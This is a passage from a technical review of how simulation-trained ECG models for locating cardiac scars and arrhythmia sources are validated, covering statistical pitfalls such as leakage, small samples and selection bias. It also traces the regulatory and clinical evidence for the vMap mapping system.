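Here $N$ is a smooth random pattern, $T$ rises from 0 at the outer surface of the heart wall to 1 at the inner surface, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Scars therefore form most easily near the inner surface. The border zone is always the living tissue within 2 mm of the scar. The electrical wave travels at 10 percent of its normal speed in scar and 50 percent in the border zone. A network can learn these regularities, which helps on simulated test hearts but not necessarily in patients. The border-zone score partly measures how well the network has learned the 2 mm rule.

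Wang and colleagues tested real scars in 17 cases, but the abstract doesn't mention the result. The Dice overlap for scar was 0.23. If the predicted and true scars are the same size, the Dice overlap equals the share of the scar that the network finds, so this share would have fallen from about three quarters to less than one quarter. A coarser score, based on the standard segments of the left ventricle, fell from 0.74 to 0.45, so the network was better at finding the scar's general area than its outline. The paper gives no border-zone result for the real cases to compare with the 0.55 in the abstract.

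The best correction is to test on patients and report that result beside the simulated one. When patient data aren't available yet, a second simulator can reveal some of the overestimate. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the body with electrical currents, recommends an independent forward model, or at least a much finer mesh that isn't a subdivision of the first. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) covers a very different inverse problem, but its advice applies here: changing the mesh is not enough, and the noise, physics and shape representation should also differ.

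*AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a weaker version of this test. The researchers trained a seismic imaging method on data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from a less accurate one. The change had almost no effect on performance, which suggests that the method hadn't learned quirks of the numerical scheme. The test is weaker because both schemes solve the same equations. For the heart, a harder test would be to train on eikonal signals from a uniform torso and test on monodomain signals from a torso with lungs and fat. Monaci's team ran a partial test of this kind by altering the torsos in their simulations.

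### Near-copies in the training and test sets

The 2,496 simulated ECGs of Doste and colleagues are far from independent, because each of the 16 hearts contributes 156 of them (12 beats with 13 electrode placements each). The paper doesn't mention grouping the five cross-validation folds by heart. If the researchers divided the ECGs at random, with four fifths in the training set each time, the training set contained on average 9.6 of the other 12 versions of a test ECG's beat, and 124 of the other 155 ECGs from the same heart.

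A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such a set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ECGs, $m$ is the number per heart and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors on two ECGs from the same heart. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 2,496 ECGs equivalent to only about 151 independent ones. At 0.5 they are equivalent to 32, and at 1 to 16, the number of hearts. Nobody has published the correlation for this set.

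Blending pairs of ECGs to enlarge the set can make the problem worse, because a blended ECG resembles both of its sources. For the classifier with ten features, blending raised the cross-validated accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87. But accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on the 334 patients from Ningbo and stayed at 0.77 on the 31 from Barcelona. We would expect this pattern if the blended signals made cross-validation easier without improving the classifier, but it doesn't prove that they did.

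In *Automatic ECG-based Discrimination of 20 Atrial Flutter Mechanisms*, Luongo, Schuler and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy can depend on using the same anatomy in training and testing. They simulated 20 kinds of atrial flutter in eight atrial models and eight torsos, which gave 2,512 ECGs, and trained a network to tell the kinds apart.

| How they divided the ECGs | Test accuracy |
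|---|---|
| At random | 89.8% |
| One torso held out | 89.0% |
| One atrial model held out | 59.8% |

The error rate quadrupled when the classifier was tested on atria it had not been trained on, but hardly changed when the torso was new. The most useful feature was the time the wave takes to complete one circuit, which gave 74 percent accuracy by itself. In a heart from the training data with fixed conduction speeds, this time largely identifies the circuit, but the same circuit takes longer in a larger heart. Even the 59.8 percent accuracy on held-out atria may be slightly too high, because the researchers used half of the ECGs from those atria to choose the features and the other half to test.

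Holding out torsos would have made the accuracy look more reliable than it was here, so it's important to hold out whichever part of the anatomy affects the prediction. The drop in accuracy also depends on the features. When the same group classified atrial fibrillation with features chosen to depend less on anatomy, holding out an atrial model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

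Models trained on real ECGs have the same problem when one patient's heartbeats are in both the training and test sets. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram* lists models whose accuracy of more than 99 percent fell by 4 to 8 points in stricter tests, such as tests on new patients. In some studies that located the infarct or used data from a different source, accuracy fell to about 55 percent. Of the publications in the review, 36 percent didn't report how they had divided their data. Some papers disclose the problem, such as *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers*, which states that its folds share patients and that this can inflate the results.

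To correct this, researchers can assign each whole heart to either the training or the test set before doing anything else, including blending. Pilia and colleagues did this with their 1,000 heart models. Their simulated test set has 264,978 signals from 150 hearts, and the uncertainty of the result depends mostly on the number of hearts. To estimate that uncertainty, researchers can repeatedly draw 150 hearts at random with replacement, keep all the signals of each heart they draw, and measure how much the result varies. The 67 clinical beats in that study came from 37 patients, so for the clinical result they should draw patients rather than beats.

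### Choosing a model after seeing the patient results

A test on patients measures a model's accuracy fairly only if researchers did not use the test results to choose the model. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true accuracy of 75 percent and make their mistakes independently. On 31 patients, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the best score will average about 87 percent. On 334 patients, the best score will average about 79 percent. Real classifiers trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but researchers often compare far more than ten. For example, Doste and colleagues scored 4,095 combinations of leads on their two groups of patients.

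This error is hard to spot because researchers rarely report everything they tried. One sign is an abstract that gives only the best of many versions in the results table. Doste and colleagues trained six classifiers purely on simulated signals. Accuracy on the Barcelona patients ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, and the abstract gives 0.84. Another sign is a processing step added late, such as Pilia and colleagues' filter. They disclose in the paper when they added it, but in the abstract they give only the filtered errors, 32 to 41 mm, and say that they did not optimise the method on the clinical data.

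To prevent this, researchers can use one group of patients to choose the leads, filter, network and decision threshold, and fix those choices before looking at a second group reserved for the final test. If there are too few patients for two groups, they can use nested cross-validation. They hold out some patients, make every choice using only the others, test once on the held-out patients, and repeat with different patients held out. A good idea that comes after the test is still worth publishing alongside the original result, with a note that it needs to be confirmed in new patients.

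### Too few patients

In their test on atrial fibrillation, Luongo and colleagues correctly classified 17 of the 23 patients with drivers near the pulmonary veins and 19 of the 23 others. These results are usually quoted as a sensitivity of 73.9 percent and a specificity of 82.6 percent, but with so few patients the decimal places mean very little. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true proportion:

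$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ is the number of patients and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from 54 to 87 percent for 17 out of 23, and from 63 to 93 percent for 19 out of 23.

The simulated sensitivity was 95.5 percent, well above the interval for patients, so the classifier is probably less sensitive in patients than in simulation. The simulated specificity was 76.3 percent, which lies inside the interval for patients, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The second ECG from each patient doesn't narrow the intervals much, because it adds no new people. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 246 patients with the condition, and a similar number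 without it to estimate specificity as precisely.

Many papers leave out this uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on image segmentation (outlining structures in images) from MICCAI 2023, a large medical imaging conference. More than half did not assess how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) found that no classification paper from the same conference reported a standard deviation on an independent test set. These papers are about images, not ECGs, but PAA-Net's result on 17 real cases also lacks a confidence interval. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when companies submit an AI device for approval.

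### Equal groups and real frequencies

In the test on atrial fibrillation, which had two groups of equal size, 81 percent of the patients whom the classifier placed in the pulmonary-vein group belonged there. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

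Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients and only 200 of them have drivers near the veins. With a sensitivity of 73.9 percent, the classifier finds 148 of the 200. With a specificity of 82.6 percent, it also wrongly places 139 of the other 800 in this group. Only 148 of its 287 positive results (52 percent) are right, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

The small sample also makes the positive predictive value uncertain. At a prevalence of 20 percent, it is about a quarter at the lower ends of both Wilson intervals and about three quarters at the upper ends. Negative results become more reliable as the condition becomes rarer. They were right 76 percent of the time in the study and would be right 93 percent of the time at a prevalence of 20 percent, though calling everyone negative would be right for 80 percent of patients.

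We can't tell from the paper which prevalence is realistic. Luongo and colleagues describe the 46 patients as consecutive, which would mean about half of such patients at their hospitals respond at once to the isolation. But they also describe the patients as a case group and a control group, and two groups of exactly 23 look more like a deliberate choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting predictive values for several plausible prevalences.

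An average over simulated cases can mislead in the same way if the simulation includes each type of case equally often. PAA-Net's Dice overlap of 0.74 is a mean over infarcts of different sizes and locations. For infarcts spanning the full thickness of the side wall, the overlap was 0.87 for large ones and 0.32 for small ones. In a hospital where most infarcts are small, the mean would be much lower, even if the simulator were perfect.

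### Patients who are easier than usual

Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between hospitals, because some hospitals see more patients who are hard to diagnose. Test sets tend to leave out the hardest cases. For example, the labels for the Barcelona patients came from successful ablations, so patients whose source the doctors never found can't have a label. A prediction may be most useful for these patients.

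Studies can also exclude patients because of poor image quality. Wang and colleagues collected 230 MRI cases for PAA-Net, but only 130 were good enough to build and simulate a heart. The reported accuracy leaves out the other 43 percent, but a hospital would have patients like them. If a method gives the right answer for 86 percent of the patients it can process, but can't process one in five, it gives the right answer for only 69 percent of all patients.

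The signals may be unusually clean too. The Barcelona ECGs and those in the fibrillation study were recorded during the procedure, when the patient is lying down and staff are watching the equipment. A doctor planning that procedure would have to use an earlier ECG, perhaps from a busy ward. The paced beats in the study by Pilia and colleagues may also be easier cases than arrhythmias that start in diseased tissue.

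Selection doesn't always make a test easier. Tightly trimming the recordings may have made Pilia and colleagues' test harder. Reporting what happened to every patient is therefore better than guessing the direction of the bias. A paper should say how many patients the researchers considered, and how many they excluded and why. Its results should include the cases where the model gave no answer.

### Uncertain answers in patients

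Errors in the reference labels usually make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier that chooses between two groups is right for 90 percent of patients, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors. The classifier and the label agree when both are right (81 percent of patients) or both are wrong (1 percent), so the measured accuracy is 82 percent.

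Measured accuracy can be too high when the classifier and the labels share errors. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong and the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes, its measured accuracy is 100 percent but its true accuracy is 90 percent. The radiation case from Monaci's team carries this risk because the recording that supplied the network's ECG also helped the doctors choose the target. To guard against shared errors, researchers need a reference from a different measurement, such as a catheter recording from inside the heart.

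Sometimes the label is accurate but measures something other than the intended target. The fibrillation study's results are direct evidence about predicting the immediate effect of treatment but only indirect evidence about locating drivers, although the paper's title mentions both.

PAA-Net's reported accuracy could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues call contrast-enhanced MRI the gold standard for scars, but they don't say how they outlined the scars in the 17 real cases. When a scar is thin, a small shift between the scan and the heart model could greatly lower the Dice overlap. If two experts outlined each scar independently, their agreement would show how high a score a network could reasonably achieve.

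### Confidence that holds only in simulation

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers it gives an 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time. Researchers can check this on thousands of simulated signals, as they did for the pressure-wave network, but the result holds only for signals from that simulator.

The ranking network of Pilia and colleagues was much less accurate in patients than in simulation. Its median error grew from 1.5 mm to 47 mm. On a flat surface, a circle with the larger radius has almost a thousand times the area. The network also chose the wrong ventricle one time in three in patients, compared with one time in a hundred in simulation.

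Calibration therefore needs to be checked separately in patients. For a model that gives a region or range, the simplest check is to count how often the true answer falls inside its 95 percent region. For a classifier, researchers can group patients by the model's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. With 46 patients in five groups, each group would have about nine people, so in a small study it makes more sense to compare average confidence with the share of correct answers across all patients. If the confidence is too high, researchers can adjust it using one set of patients, but they need another set to check the adjustment.

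### What simulated tests are good for

Simulated tests are still an excellent way to find mistakes in a program, because a network that can't solve the problem on signals from its own simulator is unlikely to work on patients. Pilia and colleagues got good results on simulated signals, which let them rule out major design errors as the likely cause of their poor clinical results.

An inverse crime can be informative. Wirgin gives the example of finding a mirror's position from the wave it reflects. Even when the same formula generates and interprets the data, many positions fit equally well, each half a wavelength from the next. This ambiguity can't come from a wrong model, so it must be inherent in the problem. One solution is to measure at a second frequency and keep the position that fits both measurements. Similarly, a simulated test can show that two starting points in the heart produce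 nearly the same ECG and that another electrode would distinguish them.

Simulated tests also suit ablation studies, which in machine learning remove parts of a model to see what each contributes. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) defends training and testing on one simulator for such comparisons. If the simulator changes, all the results may get worse, but the researchers expected the methods to rank in the same order. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the amount of blur in their test images.

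In cardiac studies, the network that does best in simulation has not always done best in patients. PAA-Net had a higher Dice overlap than an earlier network both in simulation (0.74 against 0.71) and on the real cases (0.23 against 0.15). But of the two networks that Pilia and colleagues tested, the one that did better in simulation did worse in patients. Small differences are especially doubtful. PAA-Net's two special components together raised its Dice overlap in simulation from 0.725 to 0.739, in a test on about 20 hearts with no confidence interval reported. The drop in overlap from simulated to real scars was 37 times as large as this gain.

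Some questions can be answered only in simulation. In their study of atrial flutter, Luongo and colleagues simulated placing one person's atria in eight different torsos, which is impossible with real patients. The ECGs of the same flutter had a median correlation of 0.78 when only the torso changed and 0.44 when only the atria changed. An ECG doesn't show exactly when the first ventricular cells activate, so Pilia and colleagues could measure their timing network's typical error, about 0.2 milliseconds, only because the simulator supplied the true time. These results are sound as long as the papers present them as results about simulated hearts.

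### Figures that every paper should report

- The error of the same fixed model on held-out simulated hearts and on patients, side by side, in the abstract as well as the results.
- The numbers of hearts, torsos and patients behind the number of signals, and which of these the researchers kept separate when they divided the data.
- The number of models, lead sets and filters they tried on the test patients, with the result of the version they had fixed beforehand.
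- A 95 percent interval for every clinical result, calculated over patients instead of signals.
- Sensitivity and specificity, with predictive values at the prevalence expected in the clinic.
- The number of patients considered, excluded and left without an answer.
- The method that supplied the reference answer, and its own error or the disagreement between experts.
- For any model that gives a confidence, how often it was right in patients at that confidence.

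## Validating the system for clinical use

Even a paper that reports all of these figures may not show whether a hospital should use the model. To determine that, developers need to collect evidence in stages, because each stage can reveal problems that earlier ones can't.

| Stage | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Which errors matter, and which patients the tests have to include |
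| Checks on the simulator | Programming mistakes, and physics that disagrees with measurements |
| Locked model | Whether the test results belong to the version that hospitals will get |
| External validation against measurements inside the heart | Errors caused by real patients and unfamiliar equipment |
| Silent prospective running | Unreadable recordings, unexpected cases and the true frequency of the condition |
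| Trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better when doctors see the model's answer |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures, and accuracy lost when equipment, patients or software change |

In some trials, doctors plan an ablation on a digital twin of the patient's own heart. These trials test the simulation, not a trained model, so they can't replace any of these stages.

vMap, a commercial product from the Californian company Vektor Medical, has been through several of them. It uses an ordinary 12-lead ECG to estimate where an arrhythmia starts.

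### A library of simulated arrhythmias

The inventors of vMap, who worked at the University of California San Diego, first wanted to build a detailed model of each patient's heart. UC San Diego's *Arrhythmia mapping technology demonstrates positive clinical results* (2022) explains that this was impractical in a clinic because each model needed a lot of clinical data and several days on a powerful computer cluster. The inventors instead ran the simulations in advance, using faster methods to produce more than a million simulated arrhythmias in just under a year.

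The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared vMap in November 2021, and Innolitics reproduces the clearance letter and the company's summary of its evidence. Each entry in the library consists of a simulated source location and its vectorcardiogram, which traces how the direction and strength of the heart's overall electrical activity change during a beat. In its simplest form, a search through such a library picks the entry

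$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i\, d(x, s_i)$$

where $x$ is the patient's signal, $s_i$ is the $i$-th simulated signal and $d$ measures how much the two differ. The source location stored with that entry is the answer. Vektor keeps its actual algorithm secret, and vMap displays a heat map of likely locations instead of a single point. Doctors also enter what they know about the patient's heart. For atrial fibrillation, according to the registry entry for Vektor Medical's *Artificial Intelligence Mapping and Ablation of Non-Pulmonary Vein Electrical Drivers of AF*, this includes whether an atrium is enlarged and where earlier ablations left scars.

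vMap uses library matching, not a neural network trained on simulated ECGs, though the company's publicity makes it sound more like a neural network. DAIC (2023), a trade magazine, describes vMap as using "advanced machine learning techniques". The clearance summary mentions only forward models and mathematical algorithms for vMap, although its table describes another company's product as machine learning. In an interview for Healio's *Forward-solution computational ECG mapping system may enhance arrhythmia therapies* (2022), David Krummen, a cardiologist and co-founder of Vektor, named learning from correct and incorrect cases as a future step.

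Vektor used some kind of training data, because its validation study excluded patients whose data were in the "device training dataset". Vektor may therefore have used patient recordings to tune the matching in the version cleared in 2021, but there is no public evidence that this version contained a network trained on the library. Later versions may be different.

Experience with vMap is still relevant to trained networks because both depend on the simulator. If none of the million simulated hearts behaves like the patient's, the search will still return the closest match, whose source may be in the wrong place.

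### Stating the use and checking the simulator

The same model can need very different evidence depending on how doctors use its output. Doctors can correct a poor starting point for catheter mapping during the procedure, but they can't do the same for a poor radiation target. According to Ballatore and colleagues, doctors have already used vMap in planning radiation for six patients with ventricular tachycardia.

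V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), turns this into a procedure. Developers first write down the question that a simulation should help answer and exactly how they will use the result. They then judge the risk by how much the decision depends on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence they need that the simulation is credible. By this reasoning, the radiation target needs far stronger evidence than the starting point for a catheter.

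vMap's official use is much vaguer than either example. The FDA cleared it for "the analysis, display, and storage of cardiac electrophysiological data and maps" that a physician will analyse. This doesn't commit the company to any accuracy in millimetres or any benefit to patients.

The two main checks on a simulator are verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example by repeating a simulation on a finer mesh, and validation, which tests whether the equations describe real hearts well enough for the stated use. Developers also estimate how much uncertain inputs, such as conduction speed, affect the output. The clearance summary lists all of these checks for vMap's library but gives no results. It also omits the localisation error on simulated signals, so outsiders can't calculate the sim-to-real gap.

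After these checks, the developers need to lock the model, including its filters, thresholds and rules for rejecting poor recordings. If vMap were to learn from its mistakes, as Krummen plans, each round of learning would produce a new version, and the accuracy measured in 2021 may no longer apply to it.

### vMap's validation study

Krummen's team tested vMap on 255 episodes of arrhythmia or pacing from 225 patients at four US centres and published the results in *Forward-Solution Noninvasive Computational Arrhythmia Mapping*. The registry entry for the *Vektor vMap™ Clinical Validation Study* lists Vektor Medical as the sponsor, and several of the university researchers own shares in the company. The underlying research had also received public money, including grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

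The design protected against some of the bias this could cause. The researchers took ECGs from past procedures in which doctors had already found the source. They sent these ECGs to electrophysiologists who did not know the source and ran them through vMap (DAIC, 2022). An independent laboratory did the final analysis, comparing the results with the site of successful ablation or pacing. The researchers had also set goals in advance.

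| What counted as correct | Episodes | Result | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right region, ventricular beats and tachycardias without significant structural disease | 75 | 98.7% | 80% |
| Right region, all types | 255 | 96.9% | 75% |
| Right segment or a neighbouring one, all types | 255 | 97.3% | 70% |

UC San Diego announced the last of these as "97.3 percent accuracy". Cardiac Rhythm News' *Findings of vMAP study detail accuracy of cardiac mapping technology* gives the count as 248 of 255. An answer in the segment next to the true one counted as fully correct, which made the test about as easy as naming the region, and 247 answers got the region right. The regions are large, with only three in the ventricles (the left outer wall, the septum and the right outer wall) and three in the atria. A doctor can usually tell from the ECG whether an arrhythmia is atrial or ventricular, so a blind guess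 among the remaining three regions would often be right.

The median distance from the true site was 15 mm, and a quarter of the errors were larger than 25 mm. On a flat surface, a circle with a radius of 15 mm covers about 7 square centimetres, the area of about a dozen typical ablation lesions. Sánchez and colleagues quote a median of 11 mm for this method, which may refer to only some of the episodes. The 15 mm error is less than half that of Pilia and colleagues' best network, although the two tests included different arrhythmias and patients. With an error of this size, the system can help a doctor choose where to begin mapping but can't replace the mapping.

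The first result in the table is also less precise than the paper reports. vMap was right in 74 of 75 episodes, and the paper gives a 95 percent interval of 96 to 100 percent. This matches the simplest formula, cut off at 100 percent, which is unreliable for proportions so close to 100 percent. The more reliable Wilson interval is about 93 to 99.8 percent, still far above the goal of 80 percent.

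The goals were fixed percentages. A comparison with cardiologists reading the same ECGs would have shown how much vMap adds to what doctors can already do.

It is also unclear whether this was external validation in the strict sense. The registry entry excludes patients whose data Vektor had used in training, but not hospitals that had supplied such data. If one of the four hospitals had supplied training data, the system had already been trained on data from that hospital's equipment, though not from the patients in the study.

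### What a test on successful ablations leaves out

The study included only patients whose ablation had succeeded. As with Doste and colleagues' Barcelona patients, this makes the reference more reliable but leaves out people whose source was hard to find or reach.

A test of a similar product, Catheter Precision's VIVO, suggests how much this can matter. VIVO also matches a patient's 12-lead ECG with simulated beats. It runs its simulations on a model of the patient's own ventricles and torso, built from a CT or MRI scan, and uses a three-dimensional photograph to locate the electrodes. In *Performance and Robustness Testing of a Non-Invasive Mapping System for Ventricular Arrhythmias*, Lesina, Szili-Torok and colleagues (2022) tested VIVO on 48 patients at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam, including patients whose ablation had failed.

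The ventricles were divided into 28 segments, and a VIVO result counted as correct if it identified the correct segment or a neighbouring one in the same chamber. VIVO was correct in 36 of 48 patients, or 75 percent. It was correct in 20 of the 21 patients whose arrhythmia came from the right ventricle, but in only 16 of the 27 with an arrhythmia from the left.

The paper lists every patient, so we can also split the results by whether the ablation succeeded. VIVO was right in 28 of the 32 patients listed with a successful ablation (88 percent) and in 8 of the other 16 (50 percent). Restricting the study to successful ablations would have raised VIVO's measured accuracy from 75 to 88 percent. Part of the difference may come from a less reliable reference, because doctors are less sure of the true source when ablation fails. But some sources are probably hard to locate by any method, and vMap's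 accuracy in patients with such sources is unknown.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

Lesina and colleagues also tested how input errors affect VIVO. For the first 32 patients, they replaced each patient's anatomical model with another patient's. The share of correct locations fell from 72 to 47 percent. With the wrong anatomy, VIVO misplaced 15 of the 19 left-sided sources.

They then shifted the markers that a user places by hand at the start and end of the QRS complex. Each marker moved in steps of 5 milliseconds, up to 20 milliseconds in either direction, which gave 512 altered maps. Two careful users could easily differ by 5 milliseconds, and even that shift moved the estimated source by a clinically relevant distance in some patients. The researchers found no pattern in the direction.

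Changing the patient's position affected the results less than the researchers had expected. In 11 of 15 patients, the estimated source stayed essentially the same when they sat up instead of lying down. This is useful because doctors may want to use an ECG recorded before the procedure.

Researchers can run tests like these at little cost on any locked model, using recordings they already have. The tests can reveal weaknesses that average accuracy doesn't show, because an experienced team may have made every recording in an accuracy study.

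vMap seems to avoid the first problem, as it uses a standard, idealised heart for everyone. According to Ballatore and colleagues, its validation study found no significant difference in accuracy between a generic heart model and a patient-specific one. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Lesina and colleagues used another individual's anatomy, which may be a worse substitute than an average heart, and vMap's loose definition of a correct answer could have concealed a moderate loss. Krummen told Healio that vMap is also "relatively insensitive" to the exact placement of the electrodes. An outside team could check this by moving the electrodes on a group of patients and measuring the change in millimetres.

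### How many patients and hospitals

To plan an external validation, researchers first decide how precise the result needs to be. If they expect a sensitivity $p$ and want a 95 percent interval that extends a distance $d$ either way, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients with the condition. For a sensitivity of 85 percent and a margin of 5 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 / 0.05^2$, or about 196. If one in five patients at the hospital has the condition, the researchers have to enrol about 980 people to find that many.

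The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients from one hospital share its equipment, staff and referral habits. The correction for signals from the same heart also applies to patients from the same hospital. If the model's errors on two patients from the same hospital have a correlation of only 0.02, then 196 patients from four hospitals, 49 from each, provide about as much information as 100 independent patients, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 7.

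Enrolling more patients at the same four hospitals hardly helps. With this correlation, four hospitals can never provide more information than $4/0.02 = 200$ independent patients, however many each one enrols. To provide as much information as 196 independent patients, a study would need about 9,600 patients with the condition at four hospitals, or about 240 at 20 hospitals. The correlation here is invented, and the real one will vary between models, but adding hospitals is usually a better use of money than adding patients at the same ones.

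### Running silently

In a retrospective study, researchers choose from existing recordings and can leave out the bad ones. The vMap study, for example, excluded ECGs of unacceptable quality. In a silent prospective study, the locked model receives every eligible patient's ECG as it arrives, and the treating doctors don't see its results. Researchers can then count how often the software can't read a file, how often an electrode is in the wrong place and how many patients have conditions that the simulations didn't include. They also learn how common each source location is at that hospital, which they need to calculate predictive values.

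Keeping the system's answers hidden from doctors also prevents those answers from influencing the reference they are checked against. If doctors see a map that points to one wall of the ventricle, they will probably search there first. They may stop at a site that is good enough, and the study will record a correct prediction even if the true source was a little further on. The silent stage has to come first because researchers can't measure the map's accuracy without this bias once doctors use it.

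vMap seems to have gone from the retrospective study directly to use by doctors. In 2022, after the FDA had cleared it, Krummen described the validation results as a reason to start prospective research.

### Do patients do better?

An accurate map may not change how a doctor treats a patient, or may change the treatment without helping. Several small studies suggest that vMap could help. Barbella (2024) reports on a retrospective study of 28 patients in which procedures with vMap were 22.6 percent shorter. Vektor Medical's 2023 press release, *New Data Demonstrates vMap’s Use Associated with Significantly Improved Outcomes*, reports that 87.5 percent of patients with complex atrial fibrillation stayed free of atrial arrhythmias after vMap-guided ablation, compared with 58.0 percent after pulmonary vein isolation alone.

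In unstable ventricular tachycardia, blood pressure drops so quickly that doctors have little time to map the arrhythmia, so they often treat the scarred tissue without mapping the tachycardia itself. *Artificial intelligence ECG localization facilitates focused activation mapping and improves outcomes* (Ho and Hsu, 2026) compares 30 patients treated with vMap and 30 treated conventionally at two centres. In the vMap group, doctors briefly started the tachycardia, used the software to locate it and then mapped only that area. In the most striking result so far, 80 percent of the vMap group were alive without a recurrence a year later, compared with 43 percent of the controls.

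That is about 24 patients against 13. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 12 to 56 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nothing suggests that the researchers assigned patients at random. In its announcement, Vektor Medical calls the second group "control patients" and never describes the study as randomised. It also says the vMap patients had a higher risk at the start, which would have put vMap at a disadvantage, but other differences, such as the doctors' skill or the year of treatment, could have favoured it. The lead author, Gordon Ho, is another co-founder of the company.

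Even if the benefit is real, the simulated library may not be the cause. Doctors also started and mapped the tachycardia in the vMap group, and the mapping might have helped even with a different rough guide to the source. According to the announcement, ablation stopped the tachycardia during the procedure in 37 percent of the vMap group and in none of the controls. But the controls often had no tachycardia to stop if their doctors mostly treated scar tissue while the heart was beating normally.

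A randomised trial can account for differences between patients. Vektor Medical's IMPRoVED-AF trial, which began in June 2025, randomly assigns people with persistent or recurrent atrial fibrillation to pulmonary vein isolation alone or to isolation plus vMap, which doctors use to look for drivers elsewhere in the atria. An earlier version of its registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence Mapping and Ablation of Non-Pulmonary Vein Electrical Drivers of AF*, listed a planned enrolment of 384 patients. The March 2026 version lists 423, with completion expected in December 2027. Vektor Medical had expected interim results by the Heart Rhythm Society's 2026 meeting, but none seem to have been published.

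With about 211 patients in each group and a success rate near 60 percent, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 or 14 percentage points. That is enough if the benefit is near the 29.5 points in the 2023 press release. The trial would probably miss a benefit of 5 points, which would still matter to patients.

The trial is open-label, so doctors and patients know which treatment each patient received. It also compares isolation alone with isolation plus further treatment. If the vMap group does better, vMap could have found the right places, or destroying more atrial tissue could help regardless of location. A third group, with extra ablation at standard sites, could separate the two explanations. The planned comparison is still useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, because it tests the mapping and extra ablation together, as the hospital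 would use them.

### After release

Trials are too small to find rare failures. If a system seriously misleads doctors in one patient out of 1,000, a study of 225 patients has only a 20 percent chance of including one such case. Together, the hospitals that use the system can find these cases if someone collects them.

Vektor has started a registry called VITAL-EP, which aims to follow at least 110 patients at four sites. It records how long procedures take, how much X-ray imaging they need and whether atrial fibrillation stops during ablation. These measurements are useful, but the registry is too small to reveal rare failures. For a system that locates arrhythmias, it would also help to record the distance between the predicted site and the site of successful ablation for every patient, along with the hospital, the ECG machine and the software version. Doctors see the system's map, which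 can influence where they ablate, so this distance isn't a clean measure of accuracy. But a slow increase in it could still reveal a problem before anyone notices it in patients' outcomes.

Products also change after release. In February 2026, Vektor Medical announced a new workflow for atrial flutter, which was not among the nine types of arrhythmia and pacing in the validation study. Accuracy on other arrhythmias is weak evidence of accuracy on flutter, so the new function needs its own test against catheter measurements.

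### What regulators ask

vMap reached the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale. Vektor compared vMap with two others. One, Volta Medical's VX1, uses deep learning on signals recorded inside the atria. The other, Medtronic's CardioInsight, calculates maps from a vest of electrodes and a CT scan. The FDA accepted that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and it gave its clearance on 9 November 2021 after 174 days. Some publications call this an approval, but approval is a separate and stricter FDA process for high-risk devices. A 510(k) clearance doesn't require evidence that patients do better. In Europe, vMap received its CE mark, which allows a company to sell a device there, in 2025, as Alexander (2025), in *Vektor secures CE mark for Vmap arrhythmia mapping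 system*, reported.

For the simulated library, Vektor followed 2016 FDA guidance on reporting computer simulations. In November 2023, the FDA added guidance on judging the credibility of simulations, building on the risk-based approach of V&V 40. The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, such as a simulated heart, but not machine-learning models. A developer could use it to show that the simulator behind a training set is sound, but it doesn't cover how to show that a network trained on that simulator will work in patients.

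The FDA addresses that question separately, in its documents on artificial intelligence. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two independent, show that the data represent the intended patients, and plan for monitoring after release. Under guidance from December 2024, the FDA can authorise planned changes to a company's model in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. This could suit a system that learns from its mistakes, as Krummen proposed for vMap.

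In the European Union, a diagnostic model must meet medical device rules, which require clinical evidence for its intended purpose. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must take account of the setting where people will use the system. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

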